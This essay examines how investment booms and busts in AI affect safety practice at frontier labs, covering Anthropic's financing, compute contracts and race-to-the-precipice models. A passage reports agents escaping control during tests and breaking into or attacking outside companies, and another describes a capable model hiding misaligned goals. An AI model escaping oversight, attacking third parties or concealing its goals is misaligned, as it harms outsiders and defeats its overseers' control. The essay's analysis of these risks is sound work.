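# How investment booms and busts in AI affect safety practice

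## The AI investment boom and what counts as safety practice

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI companies have attracted one of the largest waves of investment in history. Most of the money pays for data centres and chips, and much of that equipment serves a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier labs are also responsible for most of the safety practice on those models, meaning the testing, safeguards, safety research, security, monitoring and governance intended to prevent harm.

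Opinions differ on how an investment boom affects safety practice. Some hold that investors' money brings pressure to release early, so testing suffers. Others hold that it pays for safety teams and computers that nobody could otherwise afford. A third view is that the pace of development depends mainly on rivalry between labs and between countries, and little on investors. AI shares have fallen sharply since early October 2026, so the effect of a bust is now a practical question too.

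### Bubbles and hype cycles

A bubble is a period in which asset prices rise far above what later earnings justify. The difficulty lies in the word "later". Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, a review of the AI case, split the price of an asset into two parts:

P = F + B

F is the value today of the cash the asset will bring in, discounted for time and risk. B is the extra amount buyers pay because they expect to resell at a higher price. Analysts can observe only the price, P, and have to estimate F, so a share may look overpriced because they have underestimated its growth. The economist Eugene Fama concluded that nobody had found a statistical way to identify a bubble before it ends.

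In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) used only price moves to identify booms and crashes. They searched US industries since 1928 for run-ups in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years, both in raw terms and relative to the market. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, which excluded recoveries from a slump. A fall of 40% or more within the next two years counted as a crash. Of the 40 run-ups that met these criteria, 21 (53%) crashed. The probability of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from about 20% after an industry had beaten the market by 50% over two years to about 80% after it had beaten the market by 150%.

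Fama was still half right. Average returns after a run-up were about the same as the market's, because some industries kept rising. US health shares doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Even when a crash did come, prices peaked on average six months after the test first flagged the industry, at a level 30% higher. Greenwood and colleagues did find some warning signs. Rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares, and young firms outpacing old ones were more common in run-ups that ended in a crash. But forty cases is a small sample, and four of them were part of the same dot-com boom, so they are not independent.

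The hype cycle is a looser idea. It is a curve that Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, has drawn since the 1990s to plot expectations of a technology over time. Expectations rise sharply after a breakthrough, overshoot, collapse into what Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment, and then partly recover as users learn what the technology is good for. The curve fits the internet well enough in hindsight, but it is a poor forecasting tool because expectations have no unit of measurement, the time axis has no dates, and Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement. Some technologies never climb out of the trough and others never fall into it. Someone who believes in 2026 that AI has passed its peak may be right, or may be looking at one of several dips on the way up, and the curve can't be used to tell which. The 40% threshold is cruder, but evidence could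 at least prove it wrong.

### How money reaches a frontier lab

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the clearest view of how the money flows. In November 2026 it became the first big developer of frontier models to sell shares to the public, so US law required it to publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks for new investors.

Before that, the company relied on private rounds, in which selected investors buy new shares at an agreed price. Investors in its May 2026 round included investment firms such as Blackstone and Fidelity, and the memory-chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies had already promised roughly $15 billion of the money raised.

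Some backers first lend money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Amazon put $8 billion into such notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of what it owes the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explained that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from revaluing notes. The company used very little cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held about $131.7 billion, according to figures the newsletter thezvi took from the prospectus.

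Many of the investors are also suppliers. In November 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Microsoft promised to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, some of it on Nvidia hardware (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). AMD, a rival chipmaker, is investing up to $5 billion in a customer for its own servers, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, rents computers to it and resells Claude to its own cloud customers. In the first quarter of 2026 it booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings, according to Fortune (2026). In a deal with the cloud company Lambda, Nvidia sells the chips, holds the lease on the data centre and owns part of Lambda. Financial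 Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* reasonably infers that the headline sums of such deals do not always represent separate spending.

Investors worry about this circular financing because one company's financial trouble can spread to the others. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported the International Monetary Fund's concern that if AI earns less than expected, share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would not arrive, all at once.

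Debt has become more important as the sums have risen. The Straits Times' *Wall Street sees AI bubble coming* stressed in December 2025 that shareholders can wait for a profit, but bondholders want cash on fixed dates. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the debt, with a maximum exposure of about $43 billion according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

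Anthropic's public listing came last, with shares priced at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first suggested. Reports of the sum raised differ because they count different parts of the sale. The basic offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement at the same price, bringing the total to the $107.3 billion reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut*. The underwriting banks then exercised an option to buy 147 million extra shares, which raised the public offering to $93.5 billion and the total to $119.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). About $91.6 billion of the public offering went to Anthropic and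 the rest to existing shareholders. After the sale, Amazon and Google together held 28.4% of the company's stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

### Why fixed contracts require growth

A compute commitment is a multi-year contract to pay for computing power, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If it spends less with Google than the agreed minimum, it must pay the difference, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported similar terms with Amazon. Anthropic's own customers mostly pay for what they use and can cut back. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarised the company's warning to investors that slower growth than it plans for could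 therefore strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default.

Anthropic's computing commitments are large relative to its revenue. It owes about $69.8 billion in the year after 30 September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that revenue at October's pace came to $81 billion a year. If growth stopped there, revenue would not cover the average computing bill, let alone wages. The base offering and the private placement raised the company's cash from $131.8 billion to $237.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. That cash would cover the shortfall for some time, but the contracts run to 2045.

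If chips and buildings arrive late, a lab has to turn customers away or buy computing power at short notice. Anthropic bought computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at a cost of $5 billion, and slipped from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) emphasised the opposite danger, that the capacity arrives on time but the customers do not, and the lab pays for idle machines. Anthropic's financing costs can also depend directly on its growth. It may pay some of its Broadcom lease bills with convertible notes at 9% interest, and the rate rises to 13% if it misses agreed revenue conditions.

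Growth in turn depends on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Delaying a release reduces such a lab's income within months, and this is the most direct way its financing could affect its testing.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $417 billion to $901 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* give different totals from the same public filing because they count different things.

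| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements signed since late 2025 that Anthropic must honour whatever its business does | Yeni Şafak |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancelable | thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use | CNA |
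| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the first public filing, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases at 30 September 2026 | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in a later filing | Asianet Newsable |

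Anthropic's own total is the best guide to what it has signed. It excludes the reserved Google chips and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware, for which the company has fixed no price. It includes $213.8 billion that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The firmer commitments therefore come to about $680 billion.

### The market from 2022 to December 2026

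By December 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, the S&P 500 index of large US companies had gained $30 trillion in value, mostly from big technology firms and their suppliers. Capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, also grew. The Straits Times reported that analysts at the time expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to spend more than $400 billion over the next twelve months. A Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cited in May 2026 implied about $765 billion of AI-related capital expenditure for the year. In September the bank's projection for AI projects worldwide was $1 trillion, including $581 billion in the United States, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. The two Goldman figures may not measure the same thing, but spending was clearly rising. The boom also produced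 sales, with Nvidia taking in $81.6 billion in a single quarter in early 2026.

The rise was uneven. Shares in Oracle, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to build data centres for OpenAI, fell in December 2025 after the company reported higher spending than investors expected. Chip shares had their best quarter ever in the spring of 2026, then fell nearly 20% from their record in July, partly because the Chinese lab Moonshot had announced a strong model (Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Fall to Bear-Market Brink in AI Unwind*).

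The wider boom peaked in early October 2026. By 16 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of chip shares, had lost more than 12% in seven trading days, or about $2 trillion. It was still up nearly 60% for the year (Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks’ On Track For 8-Day Slide Erasing $2 Trillion*). Investors cited doubts about the returns on AI spending, higher interest rates and competition in memory chips. The abrupt departure of Nvidia's chief executive in November, since reversed, made investors more pessimistic. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down more than 11% from early October (KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026)).

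Anthropic closed that first day at $97.17, 17% above its offer price, while the Nasdaq lost another 2.2%. On the second day the shares traded around $87.28, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reported that investors were doubtful about a price of about 40 times the past year's sales. At the start of December the chip index had fallen 45%, Nvidia was nearly 40% below its peak, and Oracle was 70% below its peak of just over a year earlier. The broad market had fallen less, and neither the S&P 500 nor the Nasdaq had closed 20% below its high. Chip stocks remained volatile, with the index climbing above 10,000 points on 3 December and losing 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

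AI labs continued to raise money during the autumn. Besides Anthropic's listing, OpenAI raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it postponed its own listing. Safety practice depends on this funding rather than on the price of chip shares.

### The dispute over whether this is a bubble

In September, before the fall, John Higgins of the forecasting firm Capital Economics saw plenty of signs that AI was in the late stages of a bubble. His firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027. His colleague James Reilly thought AI would make money but less than analysts expected. The finance professor Kenneth French told CBS News that there was too little information to say whether prices were too high or too low.

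People who reject the "bubble" label usually point to profits. In December 2025 the hundred largest Nasdaq companies traded at 26 times their projected earnings, against more than 80 times at the height of the dot-com bubble. This is good evidence that the big technology firms were financially sounder than the internet companies of 1999. It is weaker evidence about chipmakers, because their earnings come from the spending that is in doubt. If the labs and cloud companies build less, Nvidia's profits will fall, and a share price that looked modest will turn out to have been high.

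For that reason, Wang and Chen judge each layer of the industry separately. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". The large chip and cloud firms have revenue and high margins, while private labs, thin-margin application companies and speculative data-centre projects depend on profits that are years away. Anthropic fits this description of private labs. Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect it to generate cash over a full year until 2030, by which time they forecast revenue of roughly $685 billion.

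A 45% drop in the chip index exceeds the 40% threshold for a crash, though Greenwood and colleagues measured whole industries and AI spans several. The record sales of new shares by SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November also match one of their warning signs. But a crash does not show whether the earlier prices were justified, which depends on what AI companies earn over the next decade. Chip shares have also already recovered from several steep falls this year.

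### The parts of safety practice

Safety practice is a bundle of quite different activities, and they do not all draw on the same resource.

| Part | What a lab does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release | Time, because the model earns nothing while it waits, and some computing power |
| Outside testing | Lets third-party evaluators, organisations independent of the lab, examine the model | Time |
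| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs filters over questions and answers | Computing power on every request, and some lost customers |
| Safety research | Studies why models misbehave and how to prevent it | Computing power, and money for researchers |
| Security | Protects models from theft and contains them during tests | Money, and slower work for staff |
| Monitoring | Watches for misuse or misbehaviour once a model is in use | Computing power and staff |
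| Governance | Writes a safety framework, the published policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it does if it finds them, and decides whether a model may go out | Little money, but time whenever a decision holds up a release |

An investment boom can supply money for safety work more easily than it can supply time for testing. A rich lab can quickly hire more security engineers. It can also hire more testers, but they can't start until the model is nearly finished, and they have only the evaluation window, the time between receiving the model and its release. Doubling the staff helps when tests can run in parallel, but it helps much less when testers must learn how a new model behaves before they can design the next test.

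Computing power falls somewhere in between, because money can buy it, but only after a wait of a year or more, or at a steep price. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply and that it runs its computers as a single pool for all purposes. An hour of chip time used for a safety experiment could therefore have gone to training the next model or serving a paying customer. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. That portion includes safety research, which the breakdown does not list separately.

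## The case that investment booms erode safety

People who hold this view accept that a boom gives a lab more to spend, but they argue that it also makes delays more expensive. Investors pay a high price for a lab because they expect it to lead, and the lab signs contracts on the strength of that price. Every week of testing then puts off both income and the next investment. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or careless. In Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark compared the situation to a Greek tragedy, with well-meaning executives trapped in a race to the bottom.

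In 2022, before the investment boom, researchers at year-old Anthropic warned that profit and prestige would push companies to "deploy large generative models despite high uncertainty" about what the models could do. *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* later quoted the passage.

### Coxon and Kokotajlo

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

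In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes him a credible witness about his own motives. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that his concern was the future. His resignation thread describes a race to be first but never mentions investors, and conviction alone could keep such a race going.

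His departure does suggest one way money could affect safety without any order from management. Staff who own equity stand to lose money if they raise an alarm that lowers its price. But Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote of being willing to burn that equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he compared AI to a car, which costs more with seat belts and airbags than without. He expects that aligning an AI, which means giving it the goals its makers intend, will also require extra money and time at each level of ability. This "safety tax" includes time because a precaution that uses computing power may lengthen the training run. He thinks it is probably impossible to build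 an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

In Kokotajlo's view, a larger budget would not remove the delay. A very capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so developers lack the quick feedback that engineers normally use to fix faults. He also expects that a lab would have to halt several times to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design. These delays would add up, even if each lasted only months.

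One measure he favours is a rule requiring labs to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Labs could keep selling their existing models but would replace them more slowly. Anthropic is far from that 80/20 split, since about two thirds of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

Kokotajlo's reasoning gives strong grounds for thinking that safety and top speed are incompatible, but it leaves open whether investors set the speed. He has also blamed commerce, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that the companies were "moving fast and breaking things" in their quest for market share, but that claim needs an explanation of how commercial pressure has this effect.

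### How a valuation turns into speed

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) explains much of how a boom could erode safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, and they needed steadily better models to justify those figures. A price of 40 times the past year's sales makes little sense for a company that expects to fall behind. Anthropic made a similar point in its prospectus, telling investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, Financial Express reported.

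Investors react quickly when a company's lead looks doubtful. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by a still rapid 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, blamed the slowdown partly on the models, because users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that by the time the prospectus came out in late October, some investors had cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. AI shares were falling generally, so the weaker models explain at most part of the drop. Still, the lower valuations gave executives good reason to want the next model out soon.

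Releases also help companies raise money. The Greek site Reporter.gr, in an article that drew on Reuters, argued that each new capability can help to justify the next funding round, data centre or share sale. Events in June 2026 partly fit this pattern. Three days after Anthropic filed confidential papers for its share sale, it announced that it was on a path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Less than a week later, OpenAI published its plan for an automated AI researcher and disclosed its own filing the same day. Yet both companies also used these announcements to call for some means of slowing AI development, which would be unusual in a pitch to investors.

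Once AI companies that hope to lead sign large computing contracts, they need leading models to pay for them. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted. Older models can't cover such bills for long because prices fall quickly. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that free, downloadable models trail the paid ones by about four months. If that is right, one extra month of testing uses up about a quarter of the time in which a new model has no free equivalent.

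Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus, which the Reuters journalists Wang and Soni saw before publication, that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases an inherent part of staying in the lead. Overlapping releases leave testers no quiet period in which to work out what they missed, because the next model is already in training when one goes out. Anthropic also called its safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns on it as unclear, and listed it alongside computing power and staff as a claim on limited funds. The company had just released a new Opus model, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

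In the public version, the company warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The immediate cause would be AI speeding up AI research, though investors pay for the computers used in that research.

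Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that lengthy lists are common. Anthropic's was still long, taking up roughly 80 of the draft's 261 main pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX. The passages on release frequency are strong evidence that the company's income depends on frequent releases and that its managers know it, but they are not evidence that it has cut a test short.

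Supporters of this view can also point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. During a test, OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 AI agents for weeks, and some of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic discovered that it and a testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left test systems connected to the internet, and that its agents had attacked outside companies from those systems. Hindustan Times discussed the planned share sales as background to these failures. Haste could explain the failures, but so could ordinary carelessness with unfamiliar systems, and it's impossible to tell which from the timing alone.

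At least one decision counts against the claim that investment booms erode safety. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company has also said it is taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The delay is stronger evidence than the statement because the company gave something up by delaying. But one delay can't settle whether booms erode safety without a record of how long labs have tested their models over the years.

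Financial pressure may distort what developers report as well as how long they test. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) applies to AI what the social scientist Steve Rayner called the novelty trap. When funding is plentiful and investors expect a quick return, researchers gain by exaggerating the speed and originality of their work and playing down doubts about safety and reliability. One of the paper's examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, to get better figures for its marketing. Baidu was already a large, established business, so the case illustrates the temptation to oversell better than the effect of a boom.

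### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016, presents a formal version of the argument that does not include money. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone, including its makers.

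A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of then winning safely. If it holds back, it can expect s(1 − e) from the leader's win. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

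s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader takes full precautions. At full enmity it can be only as careful as its lead allows.

The chance of disaster depends heavily on the number of teams and the enmity between them. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the average chance from 67% to 42%.

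Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely in their model. If two teams at full enmity know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If all capabilities are public, the chance rises to 67%. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops nearly all its precautions, and the extra care leaders take when far ahead does not make up for this.

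An investment boom could change several of these quantities. Money can pay for more teams. It can also narrow the gap between them, since they can all buy the same chips, and a narrower gap leaves the leader less room for safety. Companies that sell shares have to publish their plans and finances, so rivals learn more about each other. However, the price of chips may drive out small labs, leaving fewer teams in the race. Enmity (e), which matters a great deal in the model, has no obvious connection with share prices. Coxon described something close to it when he told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

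### A worked example with two firms

A simpler model brings the money back in. Two identical firms compete for a prize worth V. One puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety, and the other puts in a share y. The first firm wins with probability x/(x + y). If it wins, it has an accident with probability x, and the accident costs it L. A firm that loses the race gets nothing and pays nothing. The first firm's expected payoff is therefore:

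x/(x + y) × (V − xL)

If the firm raises x slightly, its chance of winning grows at the rate y/(x + y)², and each win is worth V − xL. But each win has also become more dangerous, which costs the firm L times its chance of winning. It stops raising x when the gain and the cost are equal:

y(V − xL)/(x + y)² = xL/(x + y)

Because the firms are identical, y = x in equilibrium. The equation then reduces to V − xL = 2xL, which gives:

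x = V/(3L)

A third of effort goes to speed when V = L, two thirds when V = 2L, and all of it when V is at least 3L, at which point an accident is certain.

Both firms would do better if they slowed down together. When V is at most 3L, each expects to earn V/3 in equilibrium. If both cut speed to almost nothing, each would still win half the time, with hardly any accidents, and would expect to earn nearly V/2. But neither can trust the other to hold back. With V = L, if one firm puts only 1% of its effort into speed, the other does best by putting in about 9%, and then wins nine times out of ten.

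In this model, the size of the prize (V) affects safety only in relation to the firm's own possible loss (L). A boom that doubles both leaves safety unchanged, so a boom lowers safety only if the prize grows faster than the loss.

A firm with large compute commitments also bears a cost, F, if it loses the race. Avoiding that cost is worth as much to the firm as an equal increase in the prize, so the equilibrium becomes x = (V + F)/(3L). Contracts that a lab signed during a boom can therefore make it move faster even if the prize stays the same.

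| Situation | V | F | L | Effort on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1 | 0 | 1 | One third |
| The prize doubles | 2 | 0 | 1 | Two thirds |
| The prize and the possible loss both double | 2 | 0 | 2 | One third |
| The prize is unchanged, but the loser still has bills to pay | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | One half |
| The prize triples | 3 | 0 | 1 | All |

Adding competitors makes matters worse here too, but each new one has a smaller effect. When V = L and there are no fixed bills, three competing firms each put 40% of their effort into speed, and that share approaches 50% as the number of firms grows.

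The example rests on some strong assumptions. The chance of an accident depends only on the share of effort that goes to safety, not the total amount, so a firm that doubles both its safety and speed budgets is no safer than before. The firms also compete only once, whereas real labs release one model after another and can lose customers' trust over time.

### What a firm stands to lose

L covers only the firm's own loss. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so L can't exceed what the company is worth, however great the damage. The firm counts harm to other people only if courts or regulators make it pay for that harm. Suppose V = 2L and an accident does nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the firm. The firm puts two thirds of its effort into speed. If it had to pay for all the harm, its possible loss would be ten times as large, and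 it would put only about 7% of its effort into speed.

Mills reported that people confident about AI's future, including President Trump, say the threat of civil or criminal liability gives companies a reason to make their products safe. This is a good argument for damage that a trillion-dollar company can afford to pay for. It fails for the accidents that worry Coxon and Kokotajlo most, because no company could pay for them and the courts might not survive to hear the case.

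The best reply to the whole case is that a valuable company has more to lose. A start-up with few assets can take risks because it would lose little in an accident. A lab worth a trillion dollars has customers and a reputation to protect, and it can pay damages that would bankrupt a start-up. An accident might also destroy the prize. Let V be the value of the prize and K what the company is worth apart from it, and suppose that an accident wipes out both. The loss L is then V + K, and the company puts V/(3(V + K)) of its effort into speed, which never exceeds a third. If K is as large as V, the share is a sixth.

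How reassuring this is depends on what makes up the valuation. Much of a frontier lab's value is the market's estimate of the prize, so K may be far smaller than the share price suggests. Owners can also avoid the loss by selling early, though existing shareholders sold little in Anthropic's offering.

Accidents have not yet cost the labs much. Investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars more within months of the summer's break-ins. The break-ins did limited damage, and a worse accident would surely cost more. But executives who estimate L from experience will get a low number, while investors constantly remind them how large V is.

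## The case that investment booms pay for safety

If a lab loses little from accidents, its managers will struggle to defend spending on prevention, especially when money is short. People who think investment booms help safety therefore argue that a rich company can keep paying for safety work that a poor one would cut. They also argue that only patient or speculative investors will back a venture that puts safety research before sales.

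### Why a shortage of cash hits safety first

A safety research team can spend years on a method before finding out whether it works, and even if it does, preventing an accident brings in no income. Sales staff and new features can earn money within months.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a safeguard with a one-in-five chance of preventing a $100 million loss five years later. The expected saving is $20 million. If the company can raise money at 10% a year, that saving is worth $12.4 million today, so the safeguard is worth buying. If money becomes scarce and costs 25% a year, the saving is worth only $6.6 million today, which is less than the safeguard costs. A $10 million sales project that brings in $14 million after a year is worth doing at either rate. The company can therefore drop the safeguard and keep the sales project even if everyone there cares about safety as much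 as before.

The reasoning is sound, and economists have found more workplace injuries at heavily indebted firms in other industries. But it also implies that safety teams should do well when money is plentiful, and this reportedly did not happen at OpenAI. The company had raised over $11 billion by mid-2023, according to Vox. Yet JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reported that as OpenAI turned from research towards products after ChatGPT's success, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his team had fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. Managers with plenty of capital can protect safety work, but they still have to choose to do so.

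On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

A rich company can afford such a delay. Six weeks of computing costs Anthropic about $8 billion, at the rate it owes over the coming year, and it had $237.2 billion in cash after the listing. The delay costs less than that, because the machines can serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime. A start-up with three months' cash could not have done the same.

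It is less clear that the latest investment made the difference. The 100 employees were already on the payroll, and by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had spent only about 7% of the money it had raised, because customers' payments covered the rest of its spending. A company with that much unspent money isn't cutting safety work for lack of cash, and another $100 billion will not change much until it has larger bills to pay.

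### What hot markets do to new companies

The argument about patient and speculative investors concerns which companies exist. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2011) offered a theory of why booms favour unusual ventures in *Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation*. A start-up normally needs several rounds of funding, and even a promising one can fail if investors have no money to spare when the next round comes due. This danger, which they call financing risk, is low in a hot market, when many investors are looking for deals, so investors can back more radical projects.

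Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested the idea in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, using 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. They followed the companies until the end of 2010 and compared those funded in busy quarters with those funded in quieter ones.

| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
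| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public, before the new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years after funding (companies that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years (companies that went public) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The pattern held after the economists adjusted for industry, location and other differences. Being first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) rather than a fairly quiet one (the 25th) raised a start-up's chance of failure from 20% to 35%. Among companies that went public in the same year, it raised the average value by $54 million. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out start-ups first funded in the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure fell by more than half, but the effect on value barely changed.

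Hot markets might coincide with the arrival of risky new technologies, in which case money would not be the cause. To check, the economists looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to put money into private equity as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more, venture funds usually do too. When the economists isolated the part of venture funding linked to buyout fundraising, the effects were larger. This is good evidence that money itself changes what investors back, provided that buyout fundraising doesn't predict riskier inventions two years later.

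The same investors also chose riskier companies in hot markets than in cold ones, so an influx of amateurs can't explain the whole result. But only the experienced investors had the bigger successes.

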